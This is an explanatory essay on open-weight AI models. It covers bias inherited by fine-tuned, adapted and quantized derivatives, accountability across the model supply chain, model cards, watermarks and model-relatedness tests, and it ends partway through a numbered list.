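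Developers publish scores on bias tests, many of which check whether a model prefers stereotyped answers. Anthis and colleagues think these tests capture something important but don't think a good score makes a model fair. They concede that their argument isn't a mathematical proof, that someone may yet devise a notion of fairness suited to general-purpose models, and that they haven't measured how much partial fairness is achievable. "Impossibility" is therefore a strong word for what they show. A developer can still report error rates for a named task and population, which helps anyone with a similar task and population.

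Anthis and colleagues also want companies to share information about how people use their models, so that outsiders can test realistic cases. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such information.

### Does bias pass to derivatives?

If a fine-tuned model always inherited its base model's bias, downstream developers would only need to choose the least biased base model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether bias carries over in this way using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They first measured how strongly it associated "he" or "she" with each of 28 occupations. Then they fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he" as when it had used "she".

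Before fine-tuning the base model, the researchers added random noise to its representations of words, used an algorithm to weaken its gender associations, and in one version replaced all its weights with random numbers. The gaps after fine-tuning hardly changed. Even the random network, which had learned nothing about gender beforehand, ended up with almost the same pattern across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

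Most of the bias seemed to come from the fine-tuning data. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's relative success at recognising women in that occupation was 6.5% higher. Weakening the base model's association as much as the algorithm had for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in relative success.

But changing the training data did not always help. Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, and the gaps barely changed. In a second task, they trained the model to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups. It even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing every comment that contained such words from the training data fixed this in the random network but not in the pre-trained one. RoBERTa had probably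 learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult.

An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported a more encouraging result for upstream work. When a base model was fine-tuned to reduce bias and then fine-tuned again for another task, some of the benefit survived. Steed and colleagues regard this as compatible with their own results, since the improvement came from fine-tuning.

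The evidence from image models is clearer. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) built a biased base model by training it to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. They fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to recognise 11 other attributes, such as earrings or brown hair, and compared it with base models that had learned something less related to gender. The biased base model led to larger gaps between men and women in false detections for four of the attributes and made no difference for the other seven.

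The choice of base model mattered less with more data. It stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The mix of images also made a large difference. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the model's false-detection rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of performance, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points with a slight loss.

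Rebalancing worked for faces but not for biographies. One plausible reason is that a biography contains many indirect signs of gender, and balancing the number of men and women doesn't remove them.

RoBERTa is far smaller and older than the models that people adapt today. More recent work has used newer models but hasn't repeated the experiment by Steed and colleagues. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined over 780 snapshots of open models, mainly OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers had published weights from throughout training. It tested each snapshot on pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded how often the snapshot assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

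The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of its initial training, at about the time it was learning to handle language. Later training, including the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the overall level of bias very little. Ten models that differed only in their random starting point were within 4 percentage points of one another overall, but up to 19 points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance.

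Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during the initial training, which is nearly the opposite of what Steed and colleagues advise. Yahia and colleagues measured a preference for stereotyped sentences, which is a property of the model in general, whereas Steed and colleagues measured a gap in recognising surgeons, which is an error in a particular task. Also, unlike the recruiter's fine-tuning, the later training that Yahia and colleagues studied did not teach the models to imitate past decisions.

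Bias carries over most clearly when a model is adapted without changing its weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, compared bias in models before and after adapting them with written instructions and examples. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. None of the instructions meant to reduce bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

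A recruiter who only writes instructions for a downloaded model should therefore expect to inherit much of its bias, while one who fine-tunes it on thousands of past decisions should worry more about bias in those decisions. Both need to test the finished system on the actual task.

### Adapters and compression

Many downstream developers train an adapter because it takes less computation than changing all the weights. There were reasons to think adapters might be less fair than full retraining. An adapter has limited capacity to learn, and other methods that restrict a model, such as deleting some of its weights, can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Wang and Russakovsky, who also retrained every layer of their models, suspect that bias persisted in some earlier experiments because the researchers had kept part of the network fixed. Training an adapter likewise keeps all the original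 weights fixed.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, with full fine-tuning. The study used two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and two image models, on tasks that included detecting hate speech, classifying faces and translating from Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns. It found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair than full fine-tuning, and adapter size had little effect on fairness.

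There were exceptions. On face images, adapters produced larger differences in error rates between racial groups than full fine-tuning did with the weaker image model, but not with the stronger one. Comparing selection rates in that same case might have shown no difference, so the result depended on the measure. The null result also means only that an adapter is generally no worse than full fine-tuning on the same data, so if the recruiter's records favour group A, an adapter offers no protection against that bias.

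Quantization seems less likely to affect fairness, because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, but earlier studies disagreed about its effect on bias. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that found a favourable balance between bias and performance, and another in which a popular quantization method increased bias. Some other forms of compression, including distillation, reduced bias or toxicity in the studies it reviews, although distillation also made the models less capable.

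Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They tested 50 quantized versions of ten models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 13 sets of questions, and compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question. Average bias scores often barely changed, even when up to 21% of answers switched, some from biased to unbiased and others the reverse.

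These switches did not affect all groups equally. Across the quantized versions of one Qwen model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. The largest changes in any single version were a 14.1% fall for short people and an 18.6% rise for men, in two different models. Larger models were no more stable than small ones, and Hua and colleagues could not predict which groups would be affected.

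Storing each weight in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, while the various 4-bit methods, which compress the model more, changed 9% to 13%. Answers were also much more likely to switch if the original model had been unsure. That is a concern for screening, where the hard decisions are about people near the cut-off.

Some of this evidence is reassuring for the recruiter. Overall scores showed negligible changes on the questions most like real decisions, which asked whether a person earns a high income or will default on a loan. Another AI model judged whether open-ended answers were biased, and on some tests it overcounted the changes. All the questions were in English and described hypothetical situations. Still, a bias test of the original model doesn't show how a quantized copy treats each group.

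### When every employer uses the same model

The measures so far apply to each employer separately, but people usually apply for more than one job. Suppose a qualified person applies to five companies, and each company's model wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, as in the table. If the models make their mistakes independently, the probability that all five reject this person is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If all five companies run the same model with the same cut-off on the same application, the probability is 30%.

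Out of 1,000 qualified people, two or three would be rejected by every company in the first case, and 300 in the second. Each company's error rate would be 30% in both cases and could be equal for groups A and B, so no test of a single company would reveal the difference.

Employers can lose out as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each employer alone. Companies that share an algorithm all overlook the same good candidate, whom one of them might have hired if they had judged applicants independently. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this happens.

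*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that, in standard fairness datasets, the same people reliably lost out more often when decision-makers shared training data. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. Sharing a base model gave mixed results, and how much the outcomes coincided depended significantly on the method used to adapt it.

Openness can therefore make decisions more uniform or more varied. Downloads are concentrated on a few models, which could spread the same blind spots through thousands of products. But companies that download a model can each change it, whereas companies that buy the same screening service get the same judgements. If five employers fine-tune one base model on their own records, they may restore some of the variety in judgements that protects applicants. Each may also add its own bias, and if their past hiring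 was biased in the same way, all five could still reject the same people.

### What local adaptation can improve

Adaptation can also make a model fairer. Anthis and colleagues note that speakers of languages with little text online get worse results from language models. If a screening model misreads applications in such a language, it will reject more of the qualified people who write in that language. A local developer can train a model on more text in the language, as Bram Vanroy did for Dutch.

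Adding a few geographically diverse images to the fine-tuning data can substantially improve a model's accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky took an image model trained on photographs mostly from rich countries and fine-tuned it to recognise 15 household objects in homes around the world. With 128 training images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, it recognised 8.4% of the objects. Replacing about 13 of the other images with diverse ones raised that share to 20% and accuracy to 21.7%. A model whose original training had been geographically diverse reached only 13.1% with the 10% mix.

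Even the improved model missed nearly four in five objects, although an answer counted as correct if the object was among its five best guesses. Such gains also depend on someone adapting the model for that purpose, and derivatives of language models generally drift towards English instead.

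## Who is responsible when many people built the system?

When a screening model rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant may want an explanation, a corrected decision or compensation. But the recruiter can truthfully say that a stranger trained the model, and the stranger can truthfully say that the recruiter chose to use it, which leaves the applicant without an answer.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relation between two parties. One party has to explain and justify what it did. The other, which Bovens calls the forum, can question it, judge its answers and possibly impose a penalty. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the person harmed. Setting up this relation requires deciding who must answer to whom, for what and under which circumstances.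 For example, a recruiter might have to explain any large gap in selection rates to an employment regulator, and pay a fine if the explanation is poor.

On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which Cooper and colleagues adopt, people are to blame for a harm if their own faulty action caused it. Liability is the separate duty to compensate the victim. An insurer can pay an applicant without explaining the harm, and the volunteer who can explain it may have no money to pay. A company director may have to answer for a model they never worked on.

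### Four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for software: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Most programs at the time followed rules that people had written. In their 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues updated the barriers for machine learning. Open models change each of them again.

"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused a fault. Nissenbaum described this problem at four levels. No single person in a company makes every decision about a program. Separate teams write some of its parts, and other parts come from outside the company. The program also depends on other programs, and on hardware that can fail too. Cooper and colleagues add that a machine-learning system often contains a ready-made model that many people helped build.

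Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models go through many stages of modification and redistribution more often than closed models do, often in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable. The people involved may be strangers with no contract between them. But open weights also help an investigator. If the recruiter kept the application and a copy of the model, the investigator can run the same application through each available earlier version to find the change that turned a pass into a rejection. This doesn't show whether the person who made the change was careless.

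Nissenbaum uses "bugs" to mean mistakes in design as well as in code. Bugs become a barrier to accountability when developers treat them as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers can attribute any wrong diagnosis to the expected 6%, even if better training data would have prevented it. But ideas about what is unavoidable change, and once developers have a good test for a fault, failing to run it starts to look negligent.

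With ordinary open-source software, anyone can find a faulty line of code and often see who wrote it. Open weights don't allow this, because nobody can read them like code. Outsiders can test the model for errors, but they often need the training data and training code to trace the cause.

People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet causes the injury, but it has no intentions and cannot answer for anything. People can use mathematics as a similar excuse. When critics accused Northpointe of bias in COMPAS, the company pointed to the conflict between different measures of fairness. Chouldechova proved that this conflict exists, but people still chose which measure the tool would satisfy. Users of open models can also blame the base model. A recruiter may be right that the bias came from the base model, but the recruiter picked that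 model and decided whether to test it.

Finally, software companies claim strong property rights in their products while refusing liability for the harm they cause, usually in terms that customers accept with a click. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies have used trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Developers who publish weights under a permissive licence give up much of their control, and it seems unreasonable to make a volunteer who earns nothing from a model cover the losses of everyone who downloads it. That defence is weaker for companies that benefit in other ways, such as Nvidia, which gives models away and sells the chips that run them. A developer that publishes weights but keeps the training data secret also withholds evidence that an investigator may need.

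### How developers see their own part

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people from an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The interviewees, who included developers, moderators and users, all identified as men. Most came from the United States or Europe, and they had spent a median of two years with the project. The researchers chose an extreme case. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, but the project's leaders publicly opposed such uses and were unusually willing to discuss ethics.

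Even so, many participants felt unable to control what people did with the software. They appealed to Freedom 0, the free-software movement's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The project's licence guaranteed that freedom, but one leader who lamented the lack of control had helped choose the licence. Many also saw no point in adding filters that anyone could remove. One leader feared that filters would drive people to a copy of the software without the project's rules or moderators.

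Participants also argued that the technology was inevitable because the original face-swapping algorithm was already in circulation and rival programs existed, so closing the project would only delay it. This argument about marginal risk may be correct about the effect of closing one project. But contributors still decided how realistic and easy to use their own software would be, and they could answer for those decisions. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes the portrayal of AI as inevitable or too complex to govern in its nine categories of obstacles to accountability.

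The interviews also suggest that the project had more influence than its members thought. Its leaders banned people who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes. One participant believed that technical restrictions would stop many people, though not highly skilled programmers. After GitHub put the project behind a login wall, a leader adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one before it would remove the wall. Yet a project leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and ignored those uses because the reports helped improve the software.

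Widder and colleagues conclude that openness helps people find faults in how software works, since anyone can inspect the code. But it doesn't reveal harmful uses of software that works as intended, and it makes that software easier to obtain. A biased hiring model has a fault that outsiders could detect, but they first need to know that a recruiter is using it.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) found similar attitudes in interviews with a broader group of 27 AI practitioners, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Software engineers commonly divide a system into modules so each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Many participants divided responsibility in the same way.

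Three participants each looked to someone else to deal with harm. One, who worked far upstream, compared the work to making a machine that produces pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. Another, who had built translation demonstrations from existing parts, declined full responsibility for the underlying framework and placed "the final responsibility" on the client who would deploy the service. The third, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry, worked much closer to the users but was relieved that programme managers dealt with them.

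Their employers often encouraged this. One participant said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, and one team had a contractor write its first model card. But some developers did act. One team had a client who wanted to track garment workers through 15-hour days, and it kept postponing the project until the client gave up. Another removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition.

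The samples were small and nearly all male, and the interviews can't establish how common such attitudes are, but they do suggest why asking every developer to anticipate every use may achieve little. Widder and Nafus propose that developers add what they know to a model card distributed with the model, or that customers question their suppliers and write duties into contracts. Such contracts would be hard to arrange for free downloads, because the supplier may not know that the customer exists. More radically, developers could build systems with the people who will use them, instead of making general tools for everyone.

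### What each party can see

Even a well-meaning developer can't fix a problem they can't see. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI products as the joint work of several organisations linked by flows of data. Each organisation can see only part of the chain, up to a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. Accountability is harder still when chains cross borders, because companies can take advantage of differences between countries' rules.

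Cobbe and colleagues focus particularly on services that one company runs for another, where each supplier keeps control of its own system and could correct it. With a downloaded model, control passes to whoever holds the file, which also means the upstream developer cannot change the recruiter's copy without the recruiter's knowledge.

In this version of the hiring example, more people share the work. A large company releases the base model. A two-person software firm fine-tunes it on records of past hires and uploads the result to a hosting platform. A volunteer compresses the model, and a recruiter downloads the compressed copy. As before, fine-tuning has sharply reduced the selection rate for one group.

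| Party | What it knew | What it could have prevented | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | How it trained and tested the base model | Bias already in the base model, and perhaps careless use, by giving clear warnings | Probably |
| Software firm | That it was training the model on past hiring decisions | Most of the new bias, by checking the records and testing the result | A few claims at most |
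| Volunteer | What the firm had written about the model | Changes that compression caused | Probably not |
| Hosting platform | The declared parent model and licence, and the number of downloads | New downloads, after someone reported the problem | Probably |
| Recruiter | The applications, the rankings and the cut-off | Wrongful rejections, by testing the model, supervising it or not using it | Depends on its size and insurance |
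| Applicant | The rejection | Nothing | Bears the loss |

The software firm was best placed to recognise the cause, and the recruiter to notice the effect. The original developer and the platform were the most likely to have money but had the least to do with either. An applicant who pursued the party most at fault might win against a firm that couldn't pay, while making the richest party pay would hold it responsible for somebody else's hiring records. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another and poor records make the point of failure hard to find.

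### Who should answer?

One possible rule would make the original developer responsible for every model derived from its own. That developer is usually easy to identify, and a fault it corrects before release never reaches the derivatives. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability for the parties best placed to prevent a harm, which means those parties must pay compensation even without proof of wrongdoing. But the original developer could not have prevented bias that came from another firm's data. If it had to pay anyway, it might stop publishing weights, and universities and volunteers would probably stop sooner than large companies.

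Defenders of this rule could limit it to faults already present in the release and to foreseeable uses the developer did not warn about. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that, when allocating responsibility, policymakers consider how developers release their systems. A company that advertised its model for hiring might then bear more responsibility than one that published the same model for research.

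Responsibility could instead fall on whoever modified the model last. Anyone who altered a model would then have a strong reason to test it, and upstream developers wouldn't have to answer for strangers' changes. But in the hiring example, the last person to modify the model was the volunteer, who only compressed it. The software firm would escape responsibility, and other firms could do the same by having someone with no money make a trivial final change. Ignoring minor changes would protect the volunteer, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and compression can alter how it treats particular groups.

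A third candidate is the deployer, who is usually the only party the applicant can identify. The deployer chose the task and can stop using the model immediately. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why deployers may not know about a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several suppliers' parts work together.

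A deployer, such as a recruiter, who can't learn enough about a model can still test it or choose another. A recruiter buying a service can also demand guarantees, but people who publish free models rarely offer any. Testing also has limits, since a small recruiter may see too few applicants to detect even a large gap between groups.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the deployer remaining primarily responsible. This fits the hiring example better than blaming one party for everything, but the shares can be impossible to calculate. Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 75 and the cut-off is 70. Bias in the base model and bias from fine-tuning each take off three points, so the applicant scores 69 and fails. Either error alone would have left a passing score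 of 72, so the original developer and the software firm can each truthfully say that its own error would not have cost the applicant the interview. Access to all the model weights would not settle how to divide the blame, and an applicant who had to prove every party's share before receiving anything would probably give up.

The applicant need not work out how responsibility is divided. The recruiter could owe the applicant a full explanation and full compensation, and then try to recover part of the cost from the firm or the developer. The firm and the developer would then have a reason to keep good records, since they might be able to use them to show they were not at fault. If the firm could not pay, the recruiter would bear the loss, but the recruiter chose the model and could have bought insurance, whereas the applicant had no say.

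For hiring, this combination seems better than any of the simpler rules, but it works badly for deliberate misuse. Someone who makes a fake sexual image at home is also a deployer, but may be anonymous and has no intention of explaining anything to the victim. Preventing this harm depends more on developers, hosting platforms and the sites where people share the images.

### Dividing the work in advance

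Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* proposes a practical way to divide responsibility for preventing harm. It came from a workshop that the non-profit organisation held with GitHub in April 2024. It lists 15 measures and names the parties that should lead or support each one. Several measures have more than one leader.

| Party | Measures it leads | Measures it supports | Examples of what it leads |
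|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 12 | 0 | Filtering training data, testing for misuse, writing guidance for downstream developers |
| People who adapt models | 1 | 7 | Safety measures for a specific use |
| Hosting platforms | 5 | 1 | Moderating the models they host, acting against violations |
| Application developers | 6 | 1 | Safety measures for a specific use, monitoring, labelling AI-generated content |

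Adapters lead only one measure, but it is the most important one for the hiring model because it includes continued testing for bias after adaptation. The software firm would share that work with whoever built the model into the recruiter's system. Still, the original developer has half of the leading roles, even though the fine-tuning caused the problem. Partnership on AI acknowledges that adapters can introduce new risks and may need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matures.

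The proposal also describes where its measures are likely to fail. Small organisations may not be able to afford safety work for each use. Platforms can more easily discipline registered users who upload models than people who download them. Reporting channels would at least give a rejected applicant somewhere to complain, but the proposal cannot force anyone to respond, and none of its 15 measures provides compensation.

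## Can documentation and tracing show what a model is?

A recruiter, a regulator or a rejected applicant can question the right people only if they know what a model is and who changed it. They can look for that information in the documents developers publish with the model, or in its weights.

### What model cards and datasheets were meant to record

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a document of one or two pages with every model. Of its nine sections, the first identifies the model, its version, its maker and its licence. The second lists the intended uses and those for which the model is unsuitable. The third names factors that could affect performance, such as people's age or the lighting in a photograph. The other six cover the performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining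 caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure that affects one group. They cite a 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. Judges rejected the claim because the company employed many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories.

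A sample card for a program that detects smiles reports that, among people the program labelled as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups. The card recommends the program for entertainment and for describing photographs to blind people, and warns against using it to judge emotions.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for data. The idea comes from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. The datasheet's questions cover why the dataset exists, its contents, its collection, cleaning and labelling, its suitable and unsuitable uses, its distribution, and who maintains it.

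If the software firm in the hiring example had answered these questions before training, it would have had to consider whether its records could lead to unfair treatment. But when Gebru and colleagues tested their draft with companies, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions if they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the document.

Neither datasheets nor model cards prove that what they state is true. Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets mainly to make dataset creators think, and therefore opposed automating the answers. They did not intend datasheets to track provenance or verify what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and thought it unlikely that standards would soon prevent misleading cards.

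### What developers actually write

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had model cards and 376 (75.2%) had safety fields.

The second figure may overstate the amount of safety content, because the researchers searched for it by keyword and some of the keywords are very common. For example, the word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so a developer who merely praised a model's capabilities would be counted as addressing both.

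The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many such keywords a card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google tending to use many and Qwen few. Even the cards that discussed safety often gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions in which safeguards failed. Many also did not mention other AI models whose outputs had been used as training data.

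Models with fewer downloads have much emptier cards. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) scanned the cards of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. About 21.6% of the models had a heading for risks, but only 2.2% had developer-written text under it. Some software creates the headings automatically and fills them with placeholders such as "More information needed". Developers reported evaluation results for 15.9% of models, and both results and risks for 0.7%.

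These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 75.2% that Chae and colleagues found, because Chakraborti and colleagues required a completed section, whereas a keyword can appear anywhere in a card. Chakraborti and colleagues also covered hundreds of thousands of obscure models, most of them from individuals.

Chakraborti and colleagues analysed a subset of more than 7,000 models with detailed records to see which features were associated with a completed risk section. The odds of having one were about 2.5 times as high for models that reported an evaluation, after adjusting for model size, team size and other differences. If 5% of models without a reported evaluation had a risk section, about 12% of similar models with a reported evaluation would have one. Developers may learn more about a model's weaknesses by testing it, or conscientious developers may both test their models and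 document the risks. The study can't separate these explanations.

Models that did better in a competition, by contrast, were less likely to have a risk section. Among 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests, each standard deviation of higher accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of having one. A 10% chance would fall to about 5%. This may be because the leaderboard rewarded accuracy but not disclosure of weaknesses. A recruiter who picks a model for its high rank is therefore somewhat less likely to find a warning on its card.

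### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a more demanding document for open-weight models, with these parts:

| Part | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the card covers, with a notice that it guarantees nothing |
| Identity and setting | Name, version, type, size and training compute; access to tools such as a web browser; intended and unsuitable uses; assumptions about deployment, such as whether users will fine-tune the model |
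| Heritage | Base model and exact version; further training, merging and changes of design; other models that supplied examples, ratings or answers to imitate, and their share of the data; copyright and data sources |
| Safety training | Each stage of training, whether people or an AI model gave the feedback, and what the developer changed after experts tried to defeat the safeguards |
| Observed behaviour | Responses to harmful requests that are direct, rephrased, set in fiction or gradually escalating; behaviour on medical, legal, financial, self-harm and child-safety topics; tests for bias; the effort needed to bypass safeguards |
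| Benchmark scores | Results and methods (optional) |
| Limitations | Known failures, and anything the developer did not test |
| Derivatives | A notice that the card applies only to this release, with advice on testing modified versions |
| Related documents | The licence, use policy and technical report, any contradictions between them, and a contact for safety concerns |

The heritage part is the biggest improvement on older cards. For example, a completed card for Skywork-OR1 would list both the Qwen model its weights came from and DeepSeek's R1, whose outputs had shaped that Qwen model's behaviour. The part on observed behaviour is for facts that others could check, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused, rather than a general warning.

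However, the safety card could be less useful to the recruiter than the 2018 card. Chae and colleagues put ancestry ahead of test scores, and in their section on bias the developer states only whether it tested for bias and what the main findings were. A developer could complete that section without reporting selection or error rates for each group.

The form also has dozens of fields, and some answers could help an attacker. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone, but argue that people who read model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. They also accept that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

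### How records change from parent to child

Whether a card stays with a model matters as much as what it contains. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from labels that developers attach to models on Hugging Face. One kind of label names the parent and shows whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. They linked each declared parent to its child and compared the two models' cards and licences.

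A derivative model's card was about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues think the shorter texts and these phrases together reflect less effort. A shorter card isn't always worse, though, since a quantized copy may need only a link to the original and a note on the method.

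They also found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000 cases. The child's licence was usually more permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires developers to give every recipient a copy of the terms. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids those uses. Someone who downloads that derivative may never learn about Google's terms.

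Laufer and colleagues could only trace relationships that developers had declared. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that the parent label is optional and not verified by Hugging Face, and that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Some of those models are original, but in the records they look the same as undeclared derivatives.

### Why records decay

Developers have little incentive to keep better records. To publish a useful card for its hiring model, the software firm would have to find suitable applications, measure the selection rates and explain the results. Most of the benefit would go to strangers, and the firm might lose customers or give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. It can leave the section blank without consequence unless a customer, a platform or a law requires the information. Chakraborti and colleagues cite research by Hugging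 Face in which people rated the risk section the longest and hardest part of a card. More than 86% of usable models come from single-person accounts, where nobody else can share the work.

A correct card can also become false if the model changes and the card doesn't. In the hiring example, fine-tuning made the model less fair, so the firm would spread a false statement by copying the original card. Mitchell and colleagues saw the opposite change in a filter for toxic comments. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better.

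Chae and colleagues use the term "documentation decay" for the way safety information becomes separated from derivative models. Even fairly careful developers will lose information over a long chain of derivatives. If five developers each independently have an 80% chance of recording their changes correctly, the chance of a complete record is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

### Watermarks

If the original developer added a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise, it may identify a model after the model's documents have disappeared. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the program that picks the words slightly favours one half. An unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 words from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 such words is more than four standard deviations above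 the average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the program that picks the words, so they can turn this preference off. Casper and colleagues explain that a more durable watermark has to be in the weights. The developer can train the model to produce the marked words more often by itself, train it to give an unusual response to a secret phrase, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights.

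Ordinary modifications can still weaken a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) set out to test watermarks against the most common changes to open models: quantization, merging, fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some weights). Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after such changes.

Newer watermarks last longer. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared its method with three others by fine-tuning watermarked copies of Llama-2-7B on about 60 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. All the watermarks became harder to detect, but OpenStamp's remained the easiest. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that remained detectable after every type of merge tested, without making the original model perform worse.

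Detection also produces false alarms. OpenStamp's tests allowed the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. If a recruiter used such a detector to check 10,000 people's applications for text written by a particular model, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them even if nobody had used the model.

A reliable watermark would show which developer's model a text or a set of weights came from, but not who used the model or how they changed it. The watermark helps only if the developer added it before release. Casper and colleagues looked for safety measures in the technical reports on ten widely downloaded model families and several image and video generators, and none of the reports mentioned provenance methods. Developers may use methods they don't report.

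### Testing whether two models are related

Weights also contain traces that nobody put there deliberately. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a derivative still resembles its parent. Two models that started from different random weights lack this resemblance, even if their developers used the same data.

It is hard to decide how much resemblance between models is too much to be chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) solves this by comparing a model with rearranged copies of itself. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which does a small calculation. Swapping two units together with all their connections doesn't change the model's outputs, so the order of the units is arbitrary, but fine-tuning preserves it.

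A toy example shows why this helps. Model A has three hidden units with weights of 5, 1 and 3, and model B's three have weights of 5.1, 0.9 and 3.2. The squared differences add up to 0.06. Swapping A's first two units gives 1, 5 and 3, and the total rises to 33.66. Both versions of A work identically, so if A and B were unrelated, there would be no reason for the original order to match B so much better.

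With real models, the test goes as follows:

1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are.
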